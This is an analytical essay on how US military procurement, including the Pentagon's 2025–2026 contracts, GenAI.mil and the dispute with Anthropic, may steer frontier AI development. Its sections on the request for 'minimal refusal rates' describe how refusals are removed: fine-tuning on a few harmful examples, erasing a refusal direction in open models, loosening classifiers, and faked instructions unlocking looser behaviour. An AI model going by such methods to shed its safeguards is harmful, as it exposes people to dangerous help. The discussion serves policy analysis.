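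Some specified topics were also looser than others, judging by how varied the proposals were. Winning an award on a looser topic raised a firm's chance of a patent by 7 percentage points more than winning one on a tighter topic, although the difference was only borderline significant once the team controlled for firm size, age and technology. Together, these checks make it likely that openness itself helps.

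The study tracks firms rather than inventions, so a later Pentagon contract may be unrelated to the original proposal. The team defends this measure by arguing that the armed forces can't use an SBIR technology without a further contract. That makes it a reasonable test of whether the military adopted something from the firm, but a poor test of whether the military influenced what the firm worked on. A company that spends nine months on a substitute for silver paint has probably changed its work for the buyer, even if no further contract follows.

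Jason Rathje works for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell served as an unpaid government employee to carry out the study. These roles gave the team access to losing applicants' scores, which the Air Force never publishes, but they also meant that the Air Force took part in a study of its own program. An earlier version, *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021), reported the same main finding, that specified awards led mainly to more SBIR awards. The code for the later version is public, as are the data and code for the police-data study, so other researchers can check the calculations. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR program to offer open topics.

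### What carries over to frontier developers

Half of the firms in the Air Force study's main sample had about five employees or fewer. A $50,000 award can change what such a firm does for a year, and an introduction to a military customer can help it raise money. Neither would make much difference to OpenAI or Google, though the hope of a larger contract could still influence them.

The Chinese result depends on data that companies could not easily get elsewhere. Developers train general AI models largely on text and computer code, much of which they can collect without a government contract. A contract could still help them if it came with scarce data and let them reuse what they learned in other products. Beraja and colleagues suggest satellite images and health records as examples of data held mostly by governments. Secrecy or privacy rules could prevent that reuse, which would make the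 commercial benefit much smaller.

The Chinese firms were also used to building for the state, with about a third of their software made for government customers even before their first police contract. They could add a police product without changing what they sold to shops, whereas a frontier developer that changes its general model risks losing commercial revenue (L). For both reasons, a police contract probably changed these firms more than a similar contract would change a frontier developer.

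The difference between open and specified requests may carry over better to frontier AI, because it concerns what the buyer knows. The Pentagon's 2025 request for "prototype frontier AI capabilities" was closer to an open request than a specified one. If the Air Force results are a guide, a broad request is a good way to find military uses for technology that developers already have. But it lets developers choose the direction, so a government that wants a property few other customers will pay for, such as mathematical proof that a program is correct, can't count on anyone proposing it.

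A tight specification can still work when the device already exists and the buyer can test it, as with Apollo's circuits. The Air Force was ordering early research, where the buyer is much less likely to know which product to ask for. AI buyers may do better to specify the result and the test but leave the method open, as DARPA did with its desert race. Neither the Chinese studies nor the Air Force study tested that approach or measured whether government work made a product safer.

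## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier developers, 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, signed agreements with four frontier developers and left most of the design to them. But the agreements also provide for sharing data, briefing the companies' staff and refining their models, any of which could change what the developers build.

### What the four awards bought

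OpenAI won its award in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI won theirs on July 14. The four awards have a combined ceiling of $800 million, which the Pentagon would spend only if it exercised every option, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*.

CDAO asked for "agentic AI workflows". Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can carry out a plan as well as make one, for example by booking the hotel for a holiday. When OpenAI won its award, Breaking Defense (2025) compared the agents the company would build to personal assistants that take over mundane tasks.

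Before these awards, the Pentagon's CDAO was already supplying commercial models to headquarters staff through an Army system and to other users through its data platforms. The awards also gave it the developers' "talent", meaning people who could adapt the models to military work. CDAO wanted the companies to better understand national security needs too, and this aim is the most likely to affect what they develop.

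The Pentagon's request for agents is weak evidence that it steered what the developers built. Breaking Defense noted that many people in the industry already saw agents as the next frontier, so the developers would almost certainly have built them for businesses anyway.

### Information in both directions

The official announcements gave few details of the terms. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the investigative news site The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes from the original agreements and later amendments.

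All four agreements include a provision on sharing information. Under it, the companies could receive benchmark datasets for military uses (test questions or tasks for scoring a model), the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". That phrase covers what the companies make and even when they release it, as well as how the armed forces use it.

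In return, the companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models, report on how well the models performed, predict where the technology was heading and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google took on extra work, including seminars on "responsible AI" and briefings on how adversaries use AI.

These contract terms formalized the kind of "mutual orientation" that Paul Edwards described between Cold War engineers and officers. They gave developers an opening to influence the Pentagon, because a company that advises it on AI strategy can recommend products the company already plans to sell. The Pentagon might then ask for what the developer was going to build anyway, and an outsider would have trouble telling who had influenced whom.

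### Refinement, exercises and forecasts

The Pentagon hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This phrase is the closest thing to a request for different models in the published wording shared by the four contracts. But "refinement" could mean, for example, training a model further on intelligence reports, rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to a new database, and only the further training would change the model itself.

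The Intercept quotes no target score, test or deadline for this refinement. A developer that has promised only to refine its models can satisfy the Pentagon with much smaller changes than Apollo's suppliers had to make, since Apollo's engineers could reject faulty circuits.

The companies also agreed to send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. In a typical exercise, officers might decide what to do after an AI assistant misreads a radar report. Another term called for "risk forecasting", in which developers would predict the dangers of their coming models so that these would not surprise the Pentagon.

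Under these safety terms, the government mainly buys advice. An exercise could expose a fault that a developer then fixes in every version of its model, as happened with the government's airbag cars, but the published wording doesn't require the developer to do so.

### The critics' inferences

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the documents show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The quoted contract language is less specific. Intelligence analysis can mean choosing targets or translating a newspaper, and an "autonomous system" might be an armed drone, a supply truck or perhaps a piece of software.

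Her inference is still plausible, since the armed forces have put commercial models to such uses. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's model to help identify targets in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported that OpenAI joined a team competing in a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for drone swarms, in which its models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. But neither case shows that a developer trained a model for the purpose, and commercial models can already turn speech into instructions.

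Goodfriend also doubts the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI say they place on military use, because both had signed contracts that mention autonomous systems. A company can work on autonomous systems while refusing to let its model direct weapons, but the government has withheld the details that would show whether the work under these contracts stays within those limits.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the risk forecasts. She argues that developers have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that they tend to stress risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She is right about the incentive, but a developer knows more than anyone else about its next model. The Pentagon therefore has good reason both to ask for the developer's forecast and to pay someone independent to check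 it.

The worst gaps are in the later versions of the contracts. The Pentagon added deliverables (things a company must hand over), and the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A list of deliverables would be the best available evidence of what the Pentagon asked developers to change.

Some of the released text is in doubt because the Pentagon and OpenAI said that two documents calling for a model that rarely refuses requests were drafts released by mistake. The information-sharing terms appear in all four agreements, so they are unlikely to come from a draft released by mistake.

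### OpenAI's February 2026 amendment

In early 2026 the Pentagon sought to extend the agreements to its classified networks. Anthropic would not sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon broke with the company. OpenAI signed its own amendment on February 27.

Under the amendment, OpenAI's engineers work inside the armed forces and help staff install and use the system. The company can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The engineers could bring back lessons about where OpenAI's models fail, much as IBM learned to mass-produce computer memory by working on air defence. This is probably the most direct way that military use under the amendment could influence later development, although the published wording describes the engineers' job only as helping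 the government.

The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this doesn't show that those companies accepted less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

OpenAI published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". A term of this kind normally lets the government do anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. OpenAI added limits, but some of them depend on the government's rules. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit leaves open what happens where none of them requires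 it. OpenAI argues that the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by changing its policy.

On March 2 OpenAI announced further wording that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. It also said the Pentagon had assured it that the National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

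OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on devices such as drones, and it operates its own filters to detect forbidden uses. The company said it would not supply models without safety training and had refused to improve performance on national security work by removing key safeguards. If that is accurate, the Pentagon gained access to the models without getting OpenAI to weaken their safeguards. Outsiders cannot verify this while the oversight section remains secret.

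Another heading in the amendment suggests that the Pentagon may have bought more than access. It reads "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The government redacted all the text under it. In the earlier document that OpenAI calls a draft, "mission models" meant models designed for national security uses. OpenAI denied agreeing to the wording about refusals, but that denial does not settle whether it agreed to build separate models.

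### Eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. It added Oracle hours later. The companies' products could run on networks for secret data and on the most highly classified systems.

The announcement made the deals sound more complete than they were. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that some companies had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not give prices or say when the models would be available.

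In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Pentagon described all eight companies as "frontier" AI companies and said it would put their products to "lawful operational use". But its technology chief, Emil Michael, called Microsoft and Amazon infrastructure companies. A company that only hosts models has no training to adjust, so the agreements could change model development at only some of the eight.

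Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not publicly released a model when the Pentagon announced its agreement with the company. Michael said the Pentagon was also seeking open-source suppliers for the first time, a group that probably includes Reflection. A large company with a finished model has to decide whether to alter it for the Pentagon, while a startup can plan its first model with a military customer in mind. A startup can also show the agreement to investors, as small firms seem to have done with their Air Force awards. It is not publicly known whether Reflection did either.

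Congress did not know the terms either. In July, Senator Warren (2026) asked the Pentagon for the contracts and any changes that the companies or the Pentagon had proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms and how the Pentagon compared the accuracy of different models. The answers would help show whether the Pentagon had bought standard products or asked for changes.

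The prospect of later contracts may have mattered more to the companies than any deal they signed in May. Valinsky reports in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that a 2025 law gave the Pentagon a large sum for AI and offensive cyber operations, and that technology companies were competing for it. Funding for offensive operations gives developers a reason to get better at breaking into systems, even if no current contract requires it.

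### GenAI.mil

Most military staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon launched in December 2025. It is open to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it.

The site passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and had 1.3 million by May 2026. In July, Kelley reported a total of almost 1.7 million in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). In September, a Pentagon official said that more than two million people had used the site in a single week, as Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). This weekly figure is a much stronger sign of regular use than the earlier totals, which included anyone who had tried the site once.

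Early use was light. The Pentagon counted "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. That is 20 to 99 million, or an average of 15 to 76 for each of 1.3 million people.

On August 31 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal, both approved for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. OpenAI had started work on its version, ChatGPT Mil, in February. One official liked having several models, preferring Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for writing, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Such competition could push developers to improve their models, but businesses also want models that search and write well.

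The products closely resemble what companies already sell. The Pentagon described ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience", with chat, files, projects and custom assistants for work such as planning and logistics. Grok for Government offers different reasoning modes and customisable workspaces, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Pentagon did steer OpenAI's development, since OpenAI would otherwise have had little reason to build a version for military data. But this seems to have changed where ChatGPT runs and how it handles data much more than what it can do.

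GenAI.mil also seems to give developers no data to reuse in commercial products, unlike the Chinese police contracts. OpenAI promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) not to use data from the site to train or improve its "public or commercial models". Taken literally, that would still allow OpenAI to use the data to train a model only for the government. Fortune (2026) reported a broader promise not to train OpenAI's models on the data at all.

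Much of the adaptation happens inside the armed forces. A Pentagon team working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, the team's leader said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. He did not say how the team measured the time saved. The team builds its tools on GenAI.mil and other military platforms, so the AI developer doesn't have to retrain anything.

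### Which terms reach the model itself

Training produces a base model, whose abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it has learned. A developer can train a copy further for one customer without changing the original. It can also add instructions, search tools and filters, which change the model's behaviour in use but not its weights. The contract terms could affect the base model, the customer's copy or these additions.

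| Term or product | Developers | What it could change | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military benchmarks and mission briefings | All four from 2025 | The base model or a copy | The companies could receive them, but their effect on training is unknown |
| "Iterative refinement" | All four from 2025 | The base model, a copy or the tools around it | The published wording does not specify which |
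| "Mission models" | OpenAI | A copy for national security work | The heading is public but the text is secret |
| Embedded engineers | OpenAI | Mainly the tools, and perhaps later models | Their duties are public but their effect is not |
| GenAI.mil | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX | Mainly hosting, data handling and tools | The products are in use |

Benchmarks are the least noticeable way to influence a base model. Suppose a developer is choosing between two sets of training data that produce models equally good at programming, but one set also produces a model that summarises intelligence reports better. The developer wouldn't notice this difference without a military benchmark. If it had one, it could choose the set that suits the Pentagon while giving up almost nothing, and every customer would get the resulting model. The effect would disappear if the better set for the Pentagon were worse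 for businesses, because the developer would lose far more revenue than it gained.

Separate copies of a model for government use avoid that conflict. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) described early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models". "Tuned" might mean that a developer retrained the models or only changed their settings. Retraining would be good evidence that procurement steered capabilities, though only in the government's version.

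The three areas the Pentagon named for refinement also differ as evidence of its influence. Banks and software companies will pay for better cybersecurity, so developers would have worked on it even without a military customer. Far fewer businesses need a model that analyses military intelligence, so an unexplained improvement there is more likely to be due to the Pentagon.

In October 2026 the Pentagon set more explicit requirements for what models produce. Its new guidance applies an executive order on "unbiased" AI to contracts for language models, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Suppliers' models must put factual accuracy first, indicate uncertainty and avoid slanting answers towards an ideology. If an official notifies a supplier of an answer that seems to break these rules, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. Officials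 can also ask how the supplier trained and tested the model.

Accuracy and honesty about uncertainty matter for safety, because a model that admits what it doesn't know is safer to rely on. The guidance also has more force than a general promise of refinement, because the Pentagon treats compliance as a material condition of the contract. But officials can tailor the wording to each purchase, and ideological neutrality is much harder to judge than whether a circuit has failed. A developer could also respond to a complaint by changing the instructions in its government version, without changing the model it sells to everyone else.

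## Government versions of commercial models

A government version of a commercial model can be the same model the public uses, run on more secure servers, or one the developer has trained differently. Different training is much stronger evidence of steering. All four developers that signed Pentagon agreements in 2025 offer government versions of their products, and Anthropic has given the clearest account of how its version behaves differently.

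### Claude Gov

*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (Anthropic, 2025) announced models available only to US agencies that work in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that some agencies were already using the models, which can run in top secret settings. Anthropic said the models refuse less when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better.

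If an ordinary user pastes a document marked "secret" into a chatbot, it may well be leaked, so there is some reason to make commercial models cautious with such documents. People on a classified network work with them every day, and a model that won't summarise them is of little use there.

Anthropic didn't explain how it made these changes. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* describes the models as specifically trained for classified material, which is probably right. Anthropic could use written instructions to allow a model to work with classified documents, but not to make it proficient in a dialect it handles poorly. Claude Gov is therefore likely to be a commercial model that Anthropic trained further.

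The lower refusal rate on classified material is the best evidence that government demand steered development, because commercial customers such as banks and hospitals would not have paid for it. Better handling of rare dialects and intelligence documents also had few customers outside government, unlike better handling of cybersecurity data. Anthropic published no scores with its list, so the size of each improvement is unknown.

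Anthropic announced the first Claude Gov models more than five weeks before it won its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, so they can't be credited to that office. Anthropic said it had built them using feedback from its government customers. When it won the award, it noted that some defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude on classified networks through Palantir, a defense integrator that builds military systems around other companies' models.

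Government versions differed in their usage rules as well as in the model itself. In June 2024 Anthropic said it had written exceptions to its usage policy for selected agencies. The exceptions allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but Anthropic kept its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance.

Anthropic also said Claude Gov had undergone the same safety testing as its other models. Claude Gov could still have performed differently on those tests, and a general safety test may miss changes in how the model handles classified documents.

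### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's government products differ mostly in hosting. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI introduced in January 2025, lets an agency run the company's models in the agency's own Microsoft cloud. Accreditation is the official approval a system needs before it may handle government data, and OpenAI has obtained it at the "moderate" level for civilian work. OpenAI directs agencies with more sensitive data to ChatGPT Gov or to a government section of Amazon's cloud.

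In June 2025 OpenAI grouped its public-sector products under the name OpenAI for Government and added "custom models for national security, offered on a limited basis". Unlike Anthropic, it didn't list what it would customise.

Google launched Gemini for Government in August 2025 as a package of its Gemini models, ready-made agents and its accredited commercial cloud. Google described the hosting and tools but did not claim to have trained the models differently.

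xAI had a plan more than a product when it launched its government business on the day of its Pentagon award. According to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, the company said it would start building custom models for national security and "critical science". They would run in classified settings, with support from engineers who held security clearances. The features of the Grok for Government that reached GenAI.mil a year later are no evidence that xAI ever trained those custom models.

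OpenAI and Google also loosened their rules for all customers. The Intercept reports that OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and that Google reversed its ban on using AI for surveillance or to cause injury in 2025. Both changes came before the Pentagon's awards. The hope of military work may have prompted them, but a rule change permits new uses without changing the model.

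### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a change that may have been much broader than the one in Claude Gov. The Intercept's lawsuit produced a contract document marked P00003, which expanded OpenAI's 2025 agreement and called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely decline to do what a user asks. The government redacted much of the document. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* notes that the released text doesn't specify which kinds of request the model should refuse less often. They might have been requests to summarise secret reports or to choose targets.

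OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it when OpenAI objected. The Pentagon's spokesperson gave a narrower denial, saying that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). That would be true even if an earlier signed version had contained the phrase.

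The records suggest that the document with the clause was the signed contract rather than a draft. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that someone had confused the released records with the signed contract.

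Both accounts could be true if the two sides removed the phrase before signing P00003 and the Pentagon later released the wrong file. Publishing that passage of the signed version would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not made the full contract public, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*.

OpenAI's denial confirms what the Pentagon wanted, because Evans said the Pentagon had proposed the clause. The document is therefore good evidence of a demand signal, meaning spending and specifications that show suppliers what a buyer wants built next. But nobody outside the deal knows whether OpenAI changed a model in response, so the document is poor evidence of steering.

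### How a developer reduces refusals for one customer

A developer can make a model refuse fewer requests without any contract clause, as Direct Message News argues. The developer can change the model's training, its instructions or the filters around it.

Developers train a model to decline certain requests by adjusting its weights on examples until it declines similar ones. To undo some of this for one customer, a developer copies the model and trains the copy on requests the customer needs answered, such as how a captured missile works, paired with full answers. The training data also has to include requests the copy should still decline, or the copy may start answering those too.

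*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, overcame its safeguards. Training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened its refusals, though by less. So a developer that trains a copy of a model to accept classified documents has to check that it still refuses harmful requests.

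Instructions are quicker to change. A developer can add text to the start of every conversation telling the model that the user is an analyst with a security clearance. The model may still refuse if it has been trained strongly enough to do so.

Developers also run separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests and answers and block some of them. To the user, a blocked answer looks much like a refusal by the model. If the developer loosens or removes the classifiers, more requests and answers get through, although the model itself can still refuse.

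OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards at the Pentagon, so it could loosen a filter or retrain a copy of a model. A military version might therefore refuse much less than ChatGPT without clearly breaking the company's promise to supply only safety-trained models. While defending its own contract, OpenAI also claimed that other developers had reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It may have been referring to Claude Gov, but it named no company and offered no evidence.

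Anyone can download an open model's weights, so a customer can modify the model without the developer's help. NVIDIA's Pentagon agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, which users can modify for defence work, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusals in each of 13 open chat models depended on one pattern of internal activity, and that the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when that pattern was erased. The Pentagon could probably do the same to an open model itself, so a drop in that model's refusals would not be evidence that the Pentagon had influenced the developer.

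### Could the change reach everyone else?

Changes made for one customer normally stay with that customer. But developers replace their models often, and they would have to repeat the government training on a copy of each new one. It might be cheaper to train a single model for everyone that loosens its restrictions only when its instructions identify a cleared user. The commercial model would then contain the looser behaviour too, and a user who faked those instructions convincingly might unlock it.

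Government users can also reveal refusals that would be mistakes with any customer. If a model won't translate a news report because the report mentions a bomb, the developer can fix that for journalists as well as analysts. Commercial customers would welcome the fix, so it wouldn't lose the developer any sales. But many of them would object to a model that helped any user plan an attack, so the developer has a strong reason to limit a change that allows such help to the government version. There is no public evidence so far that reduced refusals have passed from a government version to a commercial one.

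### Should a military model refuse less?

The main argument for fewer refusals is that analysts routinely work with dangerous material. An analyst tracking a terrorist group has to read bomb-making instructions and attack plans and ask questions about them. A commercial model can't easily distinguish this analyst from a member of the group. On a classified network, though, every user has a clearance and an employer who can punish misuse. Officers also can't rely on a tool that might refuse a lawful task during an emergency.

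Critics think reducing refusals removes a safeguard. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who also criticised the 2025 awards, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". The wording allows that reading but doesn't require it. Direct Message News objects that fewer refusals transfer decisions from the developer's policy staff to the military chain of command.

Many people would rather leave decisions about how governments use AI to the chain of command, which answers to an elected government, than to a private company. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions should make these decisions. It also warns that AI systems can reduce human judgment in important decisions and amplify the harm of government mistakes.

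A refusal can at least make an officer reconsider, and it still works where the developer can't see what users are doing. The Intercept reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the armed forces had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. But a user can avoid a refusal by hiding the purpose of a request. For example, an officer choosing a target can ask which buildings stand near a set of coordinates without mentioning a strike.

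Whichever side is right, a "minimal" refusal rate is a bad specification because it counts justified refusals as failures. In this invented example, military staff send each of three models 990 proper requests and 10 unlawful ones.

| Model | Proper requests refused | Unlawful requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial version | 99 | 9 | 10.8% |
| Carefully adjusted version | 10 | 9 | 1.9% |
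| Version that never refuses | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A buyer that asks for the lowest refusal rate gets the model that never refuses. The carefully adjusted version wrongly refuses about 1% of proper requests and still declines nine of the ten unlawful ones. The Pentagon could get that version by setting a maximum rate for wrongful refusals and a minimum rate for justified ones, then testing both. Anthropic's stated change to Claude Gov is closer to this approach because it is specific to classified material.

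### What government users notice

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, praised the models that replaced Anthropic's Claude in Maven, a Palantir system for military intelligence and targeting. He told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. Maven had dropped Claude months earlier, so its users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude.

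An official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent that 20 minutes with a privately paid Claude account at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems, though this is only one person's estimate. The official also complained of being unable to connect other software to GenAI.mil, build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox. Other staff do build agents, and the site's team was teaching sailors how to in July 2026, so some of the problem may be uneven access or training.

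The official wanted features that were already available at home. The Pentagon could supply them by changing its own systems and security rules, without needing a model with different abilities. New products also arrive late. ChatGPT Mil took more than six months to reach military staff, even though it closely resembles the commercial version.

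## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, but the Pentagon broke with the company in early 2026 after it refused to let the armed forces use Claude for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. The exclusion could have influenced which capabilities Anthropic, its rivals or both developed.

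### The two exceptions

Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 the military terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human making the decision.

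These bans were only contract terms, and Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. The Pentagon did not treat the bans as a danger while they were in force, and during that period it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

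In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that Congress had written the existing laws before AI made it possible to watch so many people, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually resolve the objection about weapons, but they would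 make the concern about surveillance worse. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ultimatum

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from everyone who worked with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which implied that Claude was essential even though the first threat treated it as too risky to buy.

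Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering emails from other customers.

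Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws that define a supply chain risk differently. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared attacks on military systems through the global technology industry. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system.

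The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Congress sent challenges under this law directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. So Anthropic had to fight two cases over the same events.

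In the California case, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled them unlawful on August 27. She held that Anthropic didn't fit the older law's definition and that Hegseth had skipped steps the law required. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public.

In a four-page memo giving the Pentagon's reasons, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that an installed model doesn't change and that the company can't alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

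The government backed away from its claim about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic, but Lin traced that distrust mainly to the company's public statements. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

### Training as a source of risk

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the newer law, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges interfere with military suppliers during a war, MeriTalk reported. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1.

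According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had a remote switch. To keep its models current, the military has to keep accepting new versions, and any of them could refuse tasks that earlier versions performed.

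The majority also held that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive. Katsas called manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk because Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

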